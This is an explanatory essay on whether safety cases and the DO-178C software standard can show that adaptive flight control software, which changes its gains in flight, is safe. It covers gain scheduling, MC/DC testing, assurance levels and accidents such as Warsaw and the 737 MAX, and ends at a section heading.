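# Can a safety case show that adaptive flight software is safe, or only that best practice was followed?

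## What is adaptive flight software, and what is the doubt about its safety case?

Adaptive flight software changes its own control settings during flight in response to sensor measurements. Researchers have worked on it for more than half a century, largely in the hope of keeping damaged aircraft flyable. Because the settings keep changing after an aviation authority has approved the aircraft, nobody can fully know at the time of approval how the software will behave in service. One proposed way to deal with this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, the NASA engineer Stephen Jacklin (2008) thought this might work. His doubt was that a safety case may show only that the developers followed every good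 practice, which may not be the same as showing that the system is safe.

### Controllers that adapt

A flight controller turns the commands of a pilot or autopilot into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces, and it does so by feedback. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describes the loop in its plainest form. The controller compares the desired state of the aircraft with the state that the sensors report, takes the difference (the error), and computes a command that will bring the error to zero. In the simplest version the command is proportional to the error:

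c = K × (i − o)

Here i is the desired state, o the observed state, c the command, and K a fixed number called the gain. Suppose the pilot asks for a bank of 10 degrees and the aircraft is at 6. With a gain of 0.5, the controller deflects the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, by 2 degrees and eases them back as the bank approaches 10. The aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is too low, and overshoots and may start to oscillate if it is too high.

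The right gain depends on how the aircraft is flying. The force on a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so the same deflection produces about four times as much force at 300 knots as at 150. The usual remedy is gain scheduling, in which the flight computer switches between controller settings that engineers fixed and checked beforehand. Jacklin describes how they design one conventional controller, work out a set of gains for each of a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations, and store the sets in a table. The computer then looks up the set that fits the current airspeed, altitude and other conditions. According to Rushby, there are often as many as 30 such schedules, and each needs certification, as does the blending from one to the next. This is laborious, but every entry in the table is a fixed controller that engineers can simulate and test-fly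 before the aircraft enters service.

An adaptive controller, as the term is used here, changes its own gains or parameters in flight in response to what it measures. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), likens this process to design work done in flight. The software measures how well the aircraft is meeting its performance goals, makes a small change to its parameters, and repeats these steps until the result is reasonably good. In one common arrangement, a learning algorithm, often a neural network, adds a correction to the output of a conventional controller. In the other, the software estimates from flight data how the aircraft now responds to its controls (system identification) and recomputes the gains from that estimate.

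Adaptive control is usually proposed as a way to handle damage. An uncrewed aircraft that loses part of a wing rolls towards the damaged side, and its remaining control surfaces no longer have the effect that the designers assumed. A gain schedule would need an entry for exactly this damage, and Jacklin points out that covering every degree of damage and control failure would take an infinite set of conditions. An adaptive controller needs no such entry because it detects that the aircraft is responding too weakly or in the wrong direction, and adjusts. But this freedom to adjust is also a hazard, since a malfunction could make an undamaged aircraft unflyable. Rushby attributes the crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which killed its pilot, to adaptive control.

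Advocates of adaptive control often cite two airliner accidents, the DC-10 at Sioux City that lost its hydraulics and the 737 near Pittsburgh whose rudder swung hard over. Rushby is sceptical of this motive, and argues that a better aeroplane would have been the preferable fix in both cases. He finds adaptive control more attractive for modest uses, such as trimming an individual aircraft more efficiently or reducing the number of gain schedules. The disagreement matters for safety because a controller that trims every routine flight could do harm on any of them, whereas one that acts only when an aircraft is already in grave danger can't make matters much worse.

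Even a conventional controller adapts in some sense when it reads the air pressure and alters its output. Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues at the University of York concede in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (2007) that the boundary between adaptive and conventional software is fuzzy. They propose calling a system adaptive if its behaviour cannot be predicted from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware. Gain scheduling is not adaptive by this definition, since anyone with the table and the airspeed can read off the gains. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that an adaptive controller's performance is predictable to someone who knows its learning history. But that history does not exist yet when the authority has to decide whether to approve the software. Two aircraft built with identical software could respond differently to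 the same gust a year later, because they have flown different flights.

The timing of the learning matters a great deal for the same reason. In offline learning, the developers finish the training and freeze the result before the system enters service. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a fuel gauge developed by the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so the developers trained a neural network, on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, to convert sensor signals into fuel quantity. They then fixed the network, so the aircraft carries a static formula that can be checked in much the same way as any other. Online learning continues while the system is in service, so the formula used in flight may differ from the one tested on the ground. Most of the difficulty with adaptive controllers comes from online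 learning. Jacklin reported that, as of 2008, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for civil airspace except those based on gain scheduling, and Wilkinson and colleagues still knew of no adaptive systems in civil aviation in 2016.

### How an aircraft system wins approval

Approval starts with identifying what could go wrong. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions by how severe their effects are and limits how often those at each level of severity may occur.

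| Severity | Effect | Required rarity | Upper limit per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
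| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

"Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the condition to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

The figure of one in a billion looks like a measurement, but it began as a division sum. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which left a budget of one in 10 million for all such causes together. Checking that total across every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

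10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, as an average over the fleet. The FAA treats it as an aid to judgement. Meeting the numerical targets is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and a calculation alone is generally not enough for catastrophic failure conditions.

Software is hard to fit into this scheme. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from maintenance records, but a mistake in a program is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Engineers used to find design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA recognises that this is impossible for complex systems whose states can't all be determined, and impractical for those that would need too many tests. It instead accepts development assurance,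 a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

The main accepted standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which replaced the DO-178B in use when Jacklin wrote. It is published by RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, and sets objectives for the development process. How many objectives apply, and how strictly, depends on the software's assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable means of approval but not the only one, so a developer could in principle offer something else, such as a safety case.

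In this work, verification means showing that the software does what its requirements say, and validation means showing that the requirements are the right ones for the aircraft and its use. (Jacklin uses "validation" more narrowly, for testing the finished code against its requirements.) Alexander and colleagues show how software can be verified without being validated. The part of a neural network that carries out the arithmetic is an ordinary deterministic program, and a developer could build it to the strictest level of DO-178B. That would verify the arithmetic but would not establish what the network had learned to do, and therefore what the aircraft would do.

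### What a safety case is, and what Jacklin doubted

The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in a particular application and environment. This definition is widely used, and the ministry's current guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps it.

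A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, contrasts this with certification by standards, which specify only the evidence developers must produce and leave the claim and the argument implicit. For example, the claim might be that an adaptive controller will never move the rudder far enough to break the tail fin. The evidence might be a software limit on rudder travel, together with tests of that limit. The argument would have to explain why the limit holds whatever the controller has learned, why the fin can bear the load at that limit at every permitted speed, and why the tests cover the cases that matter. Writing these steps down makes it easier for a reviewer to challenge them.

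The evidence comes in two broad kinds. Process evidence shows how people developed and checked the system, and includes reviews, plans and records that trace each piece of code to a requirement. Product evidence shows how the system itself behaves, and includes proofs, test results and flight data. Under the British guidance, a safety case should include both kinds, showing that the safety requirements are valid and the system meets them, and that competent staff filled the key roles and the project managed safety as planned.

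Jacklin describes the safety case differently, as a document that identifies all hazards and risks, explains how the developers control them, and sets out a management plan to keep those controls working. He calls it "a collection of processes" for making sure that every identified risk has a remedy. For an adaptive controller, these would include stability analysis, measures of learning performance, high-fidelity simulation and formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking software). The argument for certification is essentially that "every best practice to ensure safety has been followed". He calls the question of whether this is the same as proving the system safe "a valid gap for certification", but concedes that software certified by any procedure that fulfils the spirit of DO-178B "might also end up not being safe".

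This understates what a safety case must show under the British definition. The two works on safety cases that Jacklin cites date from 1994 and 1995. By 2005, the Ministry of Defence had deliberately moved away from mandating particular processes and towards explicit arguments, as Hamilton recounts in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. The 2007 standard requires the argument to demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe, so even a perfect record of best practice would not be a safety case on its own.

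The doubt remains even after this correction. Much of what Jacklin puts in his collection is product evidence, such as stability analyses and simulation results, yet he still asks whether the best available methods, all properly applied, are enough to establish safety. Including the word "sufficient" in a definition does not specify how much evidence is enough. Jacklin also proposed that a safety case might supplement the usual certification plan only once there was an adequate set of best practices for checking adaptive controllers, which did not exist in 2008.

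He also concedes that ordinary flight software is used on passenger aircraft without anyone having strictly proved it safe, so it would be unfair to reject a safety case merely because it falls short of proof.

### What "showing that it is safe" can mean

A good deal turns on the word "proving", which people in this field use for at least three different achievements.

One is deductive proof from assumptions. Rushby writes its general form as

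A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which reads: given the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the claim C. If the derivation is correct, the claim cannot fail while the assumptions hold. Software tools can check the derivation, and they help to expose assumptions that nobody had written down, because the proof will not go through without them. Whether the assumptions are true of a real aircraft remains a matter of evidence and judgement. With the damaged wing this is a serious limitation. Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. Any part of any surface might go, and it makes a difference whether the piece came off cleanly or is still flapping.

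A safety engineer might instead want a demonstrated failure probability, meaning evidence that the controller causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion flight hours. This statistical evidence does not have to explain why the system works, provided the data are representative of future flights. Unlike a deductive proof, it allows for failure, so a system can meet the target and still, very rarely, crash. Gathering enough data is difficult because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

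Justified confidence is a looser standard than either, and certification already uses it for most software. It means that a competent person who has examined the evidence, and looked hard for reasons to doubt it, has good grounds for accepting the system. The FAA defines development assurance as work that substantiates the correction of errors "to an adequate level of confidence", and the Ministry of Defence defines assurance in similar terms. The British definition of "safe" similarly requires somebody to have demonstrated that the risk is tolerable or better, and that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the benefit. Confidence comes in degrees, and it can fall at any time if there is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater.

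The answer to Jacklin's question depends on what safety means. If safety means deductive proof, even a complete record of good practice is not enough, because how an aircraft flies does not follow logically from the fact that its developers held their reviews. Those practices may include a stability proof, but then the proof itself shows safety, and only where its assumptions hold. If safety means a failure probability, good practice cannot establish one without data linking the practice to failure rates. If safety means justified confidence, good practice does count, to a degree that depends on experience. Rushby argues that standards work well in conservative fields because they rest on lessons from earlier systems of the same kind. A controller that learns in flight has few such predecessors, so the same practices justify less confidence in it than in ordinary flight software.

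## What does following the software standard establish about ordinary flight software?

When developers of ordinary flight software follow DO-178C, they establish with fair confidence that the code does what its written requirements say. Whether the aircraft is safe depends on whether those requirements are right, which is mainly the responsibility of other engineers who follow other guidelines. Certified software nevertheless has a good record in service, though specialists disagree about how much the standard contributed to it.

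### What developers must show at the strictest level

The aircraft's designers give the software team a set of system requirements. The team refines these into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into source code. A compiler turns the source code into the executable code that runs on the flight computer. Because mistakes can enter at any step, someone checks each new item against the one before it.

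Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing after landing so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. A system requirement might be that the spoilers rise promptly on landing and never in flight. A high-level requirement would then specify which signals count as evidence of a landing, and a low-level requirement would give the exact logic and thresholds. At Level A, reviewers check that each set of requirements complies with the set above it, and that it is accurate, consistent and verifiable. Trace records link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can use these records to find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

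Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that a tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct, and has no way of noticing a requirement that the programmers forgot. The tests must include both normal and abnormal inputs, and some must run on the actual flight computer. At the strictest levels, many of these checks must also be independent, meaning that someone other than the developer does them. Plans, version control, quality assurance and extensive records support this work.

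Jacklin points out that DO-178B contains no metrics for judging whether a developer's plans are adequate. The FAA makes that judgement together with designated engineering representatives. It approves these engineers to check compliance, but the manufacturers usually employ them.

### Testing a decision with three conditions

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised, helps testers decide when to stop. The weakest version, statement coverage, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the code to come out both true and false. Level A calls for the stronger modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can affect the outcome by itself.

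A simplified rule for the spoilers has three conditions:

raise the spoilers if A and (B or C)

A means the thrust levers are at idle, B means both main landing-gear legs are carrying weight, and C means the wheels are turning fast. Three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: levers at idle | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels turning fast | Raise spoilers? |
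|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference is trivial here but grows quickly with n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the Level A software of five airborne systems contained about 20,000 logical expressions. About four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could be achieved with 37 tests.

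Tests that achieve complete coverage can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests give the same answers as before, and they also achieve full MC/DC of the faulty code. But this code would raise the spoilers during take-off, with the engines at full power, as soon as the wheels were turning fast. A fifth test with the levers forward and the wheels spinning would expose the fault, and a sensible set of requirements-based tests would probably include one. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the logic. Showing that the logic is correct requires comparing the results with the requirements, and the strength of that evidence depends on which tests were chosen.

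Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, suggests that the MC/DC objective serves two further purposes. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code, so the objective pushes developers to write detailed requirements. It also reveals code that no test can reach. DO-178B did not state these purposes, and a developer who proposed a substitute for MC/DC might preserve one and lose the others without anyone noticing.

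### From correct code to a safe aircraft

In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a gusting wind. One leg of the landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up properly. The real A320 logic was more elaborate than the rule above, but it had the same gap, and the spoilers stayed down until the second leg made contact. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) cites Warsaw as typical of computer-related incidents, most of which involve software that correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in circumstances no one had foreseen.

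The Warsaw landing is test 3 in the table. The levers are at idle, one leg is off the ground, the wheels are not turning fast, and the code leaves the spoilers down, as the requirement specifies. Spoilers should stay down while an aircraft is still in the air, but one sliding along a runway needs them up. The test can't reveal this problem because its expected result comes from the requirement.

So how does anyone get from correct code to a safe aircraft? DO-178C contains no written argument for this step. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed one from the text of the standard and its supporting documents. For the less strict levels the core is short:

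1. The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements given to the software team.
2. The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
3. Therefore the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

Both premises are about correctness, while the conclusion is partly about safety. Holloway and Graydon accept that this step is generally invalid, but defend it here by assuming that a separate safety assessment has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If it has, meeting the requirements is enough. The software team must also report any derived requirements, which emerge during design rather than from the system requirements, so that the safety engineers can check them for new hazards.

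Most of the process evidence supports a second argument, about how much confidence the first one deserves. Good planning, version control and quality assurance are reasons to believe that the test results are genuine and come from the version of the code that will fly, but they don't make a spoiler rise at the right moment. Holloway and Graydon found that everything Level A adds to Level B belongs to this second argument. Level A therefore gives stronger grounds for believing the same claim about correctness, but adds no new claim about safety.

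In many places, Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction could state only that satisfying a given set of objectives is sufficient, because neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why. They chose not to guess at the reasons. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to compile a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and less still on why particular objectives applied at particular levels. This bears directly on Jacklin's doubt, because the experts who defined best practice for airborne software broadly agreed on the list of objectives without agreeing on how those objectives contribute to safety.

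### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

The safety assessment uses failure probabilities for hardware. Suppose each of two independent sensors fails about once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance of both failing in the same hour is then about one in 10 billion, well within the limit for a catastrophic condition. But if both sensors feed the same program, a fault in that program can make both useless at once, and the one-in-10-billion figure no longer describes the risk. Engineers have no accepted probability for such a software fault. Instead, they work out how severe the effects would be if the software's function were lost or went wrong, change the design if those effects would be intolerable, and assign the software an assurance level to match the severity. They then leave the software out of the probability calculation and justify this by its compliance with the assigned level.

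According to DO-178C, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

Rushby finds it puzzling that the limits on failure become a hundred times stricter from one level of severity to the next, while developers only do more work to show that the software is correct. The objective counts below are Rushby's for DO-178B, and those in DO-178C differ slightly. The coverage measures are the ones Hayhurst and colleagues list.

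| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |

The tolerable failure rate for Level A is a hundredth of the rate for Level B. To meet Level A instead of Level B, developers must satisfy one more objective, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and have more of the checks done independently. Nobody has shown that these additions make failures a hundred times rarer.

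Rushby proposes a way to connect the two scales, building on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness, because the comparison is with what the requirements should have been. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more evidence can make it more likely. Since perfect software never fails, a simplified form of the argument gives

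P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and rely on extensive random testing to bound the second. Aviation practice amounts to assuming that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, and relying on the development process to make imperfection extremely unlikely. On that reading, the process would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion.

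Rushby doubts that it does. From the incidents on record in 2011, he estimated that recent software failed perhaps once in 10 million hours, or more often. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B, and he thought this testing could plausibly hold the second factor below one in 1,000. Dividing the failure rate by that factor gives a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and even the last may be too low. Rushby cites several incidents involving flawed software, and if only one program in 10,000 were imperfect, there would have to be tens of thousands of certified programs to account for them.

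Not all regulators treat Level A as sufficient by itself. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all flight controls. EASA has promoted dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job. The FAA takes a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to reconcile their positions.

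### What the record shows

In 2014 Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jet airliners in service and found no case of an aircraft lost in passenger service through a failure attributed to software. He called this result comforting and surprising. But he knew of no public data on how many defects remain in Level A software, whether the levels differ, or whether any single objective has any benefit.

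The Warsaw accident shows why the word "ascribed" matters. The A320 was destroyed, but its software did what the requirements specified, so the accident isn't ascribed to the software. If a software failure means a failure to meet requirements, the clean record is evidence that software meets its requirements, which is what DO-178C is meant to achieve, but it is little evidence about whether software has contributed to accidents.

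The software also behaved as Boeing had specified in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor set MCAS off repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The errors lay in the specification and in the safety assessment behind it, so more thorough testing of the code against its requirements would not have caught them. The assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as no worse than "major" because pilots were expected to recognise it and counter it within seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could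 move the tailplane in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator trials had not reproduced the other cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

A more recent case is harder to classify. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people on board were injured. Four weeks later Airbus called for immediate changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. For most of the aircraft, the remedy was to return one flight computer to an earlier version of its software. Radiation is a known hazard at altitude, and if the older version was safe to fly, the newer one had presumably lost some protection against corrupted data. That would point to a gap in the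 requirements or in the assessment of the change, though Airbus's announcement did not settle the matter.

Only one body of published evidence compares the assurance levels directly, and it is weaker than it looks. In the 1990s, when the British Ministry of Defence was about to take delivery of the C-130J Hercules military transport, it decided to have third parties examine the aircraft's many safety-critical software systems by static analysis, which means studying a program without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998). In 2003, Andy German of the defence technology company QinetiQ wrote in CrossTalk, an American defence journal, about lessons from analysing British military aircraft software. Daniels identifies the C-130J as the source of those lessons. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code, and German reported no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between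 Level A and Level B.

The programming language seemed to matter much more. The worst program in C had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, while code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for checking, averaged four. About 1 per cent of all anomalies had safety implications.

The comparison may be weak evidence that MC/DC and the extra independence at Level A achieve little, because most of the programs may not have been fully tested when they were analysed. Daniels (2019), who had led one of the analysis teams, called the published analysis flawed in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a safety mailing list. He wrote that the schedule was tight and his team had to examine the code before anyone had tested it. Some programs might have completed the full DO-178B verification, he wrote, but most had not. Testing to MC/DC is the main difference between Level A and Level B, so there would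 be little reason to expect their results to differ before the tests had run. The timing is not entirely clear, because the contractor Aerosystems, which analysed about half of the software, is also on record as having found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A. Those errors would be evidence against relying on testing alone, but they would not show that the two levels perform equally well.

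The good record therefore has two possible explanations. The first is that the process works. Rushby observes that essentially all known failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors, as one would expect if the checks along the chain catch most coding mistakes. This pattern is probably the best evidence for the standard, although Rushby notes that companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about flaws only when an incident leads to a report.

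On the second reading, much of the credit belongs to factors that compliance records don't capture. Rushby lists several, including the field's conservatism, with major innovations arriving only every 10 or 20 years. Investigators examine every accident and serious incident. Few companies build these systems, most have long experience and a strong safety culture, and aircraft manufacturers have traditionally monitored their suppliers closely. Daniels adds that pilots may have been compensating for software faults. When faulty motion data upset a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

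The quality of flight software probably depends both on the standard's objectives and on developers' experience and safety culture. If the objectives matter most, a new company that meets them all should produce software about as good as an established company's, but if experience and culture matter most, its software could be much worse despite the same paperwork. Rushby was already worried in 2011 about developers outsourcing work to firms with no tradition of safety culture, under looser supervision than before. The service record can't be used to determine which matters most, because the companies that followed the standard were largely the same ones that had the experience.

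Daniels proposed a modest experiment that might begin to show what the work at each level achieves. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. A second would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and then Level A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent at each stage. He warned that without such data, companies looking for savings could drop an objective that matters and find out only after an accident.

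## Why does learning in flight weaken the case from good practice?

Developers of an adaptive controller can still follow most of DO-178C, but they struggle with the parts that concern how the aircraft will behave. With ordinary software, they write down what the program should do, test it against that description, and fly the program they tested. Learning in flight weakens each step, because the controller's behaviour depends partly on numbers that don't exist when the developers write the requirements and run the tests.

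### Where the argument breaks

DO-178B expects requirements to describe the software's behaviour completely, but Rushby points out that the requirements for a fully adaptive controller are incomplete on purpose, because its designers want it to learn some of its behaviour in flight. He sees no clear way for such a controller to comply. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) came to a similar view in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. They surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for civil aviation and looked for certification gaps in each approach. They observe that current certification is based on the idea that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters operation.

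Good performance is also hard to specify for an adaptive controller. Engineers rate a conventional controller by its gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the aircraft became unstable, and by its phase margin, a similar allowance for delay. A requirement can set a minimum for each. Jacklin argues that these margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing, although engineers can still calculate them in simulation, one moment at a time.

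Adaptive software can learn too many possible settings to test them all. Learned parameters are real numbers, so, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, they can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range. If a controller learns 12 gains and the testers try only ten values of each, there are a trillion combinations. At 100 tests a second, testing them would take more than 300 years for a single airspeed, altitude and weight.

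Ordinary software can have an enormous number of possible inputs too. Testers divide them into equivalence classes, ranges that the program should treat alike, and try a few values from each. In the ground-spoiler rule, for example, a wheel speed is either above the threshold or below it, so a few speeds can represent all the others. Learned gains have no obvious boundaries like this, and a small change in one gain might matter only when another happens to be high.

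A test also needs an expected result. With the fixed gain in the earlier banking example, the tester expects 2 degrees of aileron. If the gain has been changing for six months, the expected result depends on what the controller has learned. Wilkinson and colleagues call this learned state unobservable and therefore unknown. That seems too strong for a test on the ground, where testers could load whatever gains they liked. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that their example controller is deterministic once the starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined. But testers can't know which values a particular aircraft will have when it meets a particular gust.

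They also can't always check the learned values against a correct set, because there may be more than one. Jacklin mentions two accelerometers on a wing that measure the same acceleration. Suppose a network multiplies each reading by a learned weight and adds the results, and the correct output is the acceleration. Any two weights that add up to 1 will work if both sensors are healthy, so a test with healthy sensors would pass the pair 0.5 and 0.5 and also the pair 100 and −99. But if the first sensor drifts slightly and reads 1.01 while the other reads 1.00, the output is 1.005 with the first pair of weights and 2 with the second.

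Learned values can even get worse in calm flight. When a controller is doing well, the errors it learns from are small compared with sensor noise. Jacklin says the learning algorithm may then start to fit the noise, causing its estimates to diverge. Designers can add small deliberate disturbances to the controls to give the algorithm useful information, which makes the flight somewhat less steady, or they can switch off learning when the error is small. Without either precaution, a controller that passed all its tests might deteriorate during an uneventful cruise.

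Structural coverage helps little here. The spoiler software's logic determined its behaviour, so testers who exercised each condition also tested that behaviour. The core of a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and the same statements run whatever the weights are. A single test could cover all of this arithmetic without showing how the network would behave with different weights.

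### A verified engine with unchecked rules

Alexander and colleagues call the program that carries out this arithmetic the network's engine, and describe it as an interpreter for a set of learned rules. A developer could load an engine built to Level A with weights that steady the aircraft in a gust, or with weights that tip it further over. The reviews, trace records and coverage results for the engine would be identical in both cases, because they verify the engine's implementation but do not validate the behaviour the weights produce.

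Alexander and colleagues conclude that a safety case based on that evidence would not be compelling. They suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading. In their view, the argument for an adaptive system must rest mainly on product evidence, supported by process evidence.

The same objection applies at first to a network that developers freeze before delivery, since it also runs on an engine, but somebody can examine its learned rules before the aircraft flies. For the fuel gauge described earlier, the developers compared the trained network with verification data and then showed mathematically that its output stayed within bounds between the test points. When a controller learns in flight, such an examination covers only the rules it starts with.

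*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) offers some encouragement about machine learning more generally, arguing that a machine-learning workflow can satisfy the objectives for Level D despite major incompatibilities with traditional software development. But Level D is much easier to meet than Level A, which would apply to a flight controller whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft.

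### Could an adaptive controller meet the standard anyway?

Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and marked those that are harder for adaptive software. There are only six:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements, including derived ones
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the overall plan for certifying the software
- the life-cycle data, meaning the records of development

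He counts the plan for certification and the life-cycle data among the harder topics, partly because they depend on the other four and partly because nobody has well-established procedures for designing and testing adaptive controllers. The 19 topics he considers no harder include the development plan, coding standards, version control, quality assurance, problem reports and the code. They also include the safety assessment, though he notes that it would be more complex.

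Six out of 25 understates the problem. Most of the other 19 belong to what Holloway and Graydon identified as the argument about confidence. The six include defining correct behaviour and deciding how to test for it. An adaptive controller could therefore come with plenty of sound process evidence, but much of it would show only that people carefully carried out checks that no longer establish much.

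Jacklin reports that some developers think the methods already used for conventional software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, citing a 2005 conference talk by V. Santhanam. Jacklin accepts that developers can document requirements and verification methods for an adaptive controller. But he argues that DO-178B has no metrics for judging whether those documents are adequate, so the FAA and its designated engineers would have to judge them with no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to guide them.

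Santhanam and Rushby also seem to disagree, but they may have different requirements in mind. A developer could write a complete requirement for the learning rule, stating exactly how much each gain should change in response to a given error, and programmers could implement the rule and testers could check it. Rushby's further objection is that an adaptive controller is "not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm", but here the algorithm would be fixed, and only the numbers it works on would change. However, the developer could not specify in the same detail how the aircraft should respond after months of such changes.

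So Santhanam may well be right that an adaptive controller could meet the standard. That would make Jacklin's doubt more serious, because software could then comply fully before anyone had established how the aircraft would behave.

### The FAA study, objective by objective

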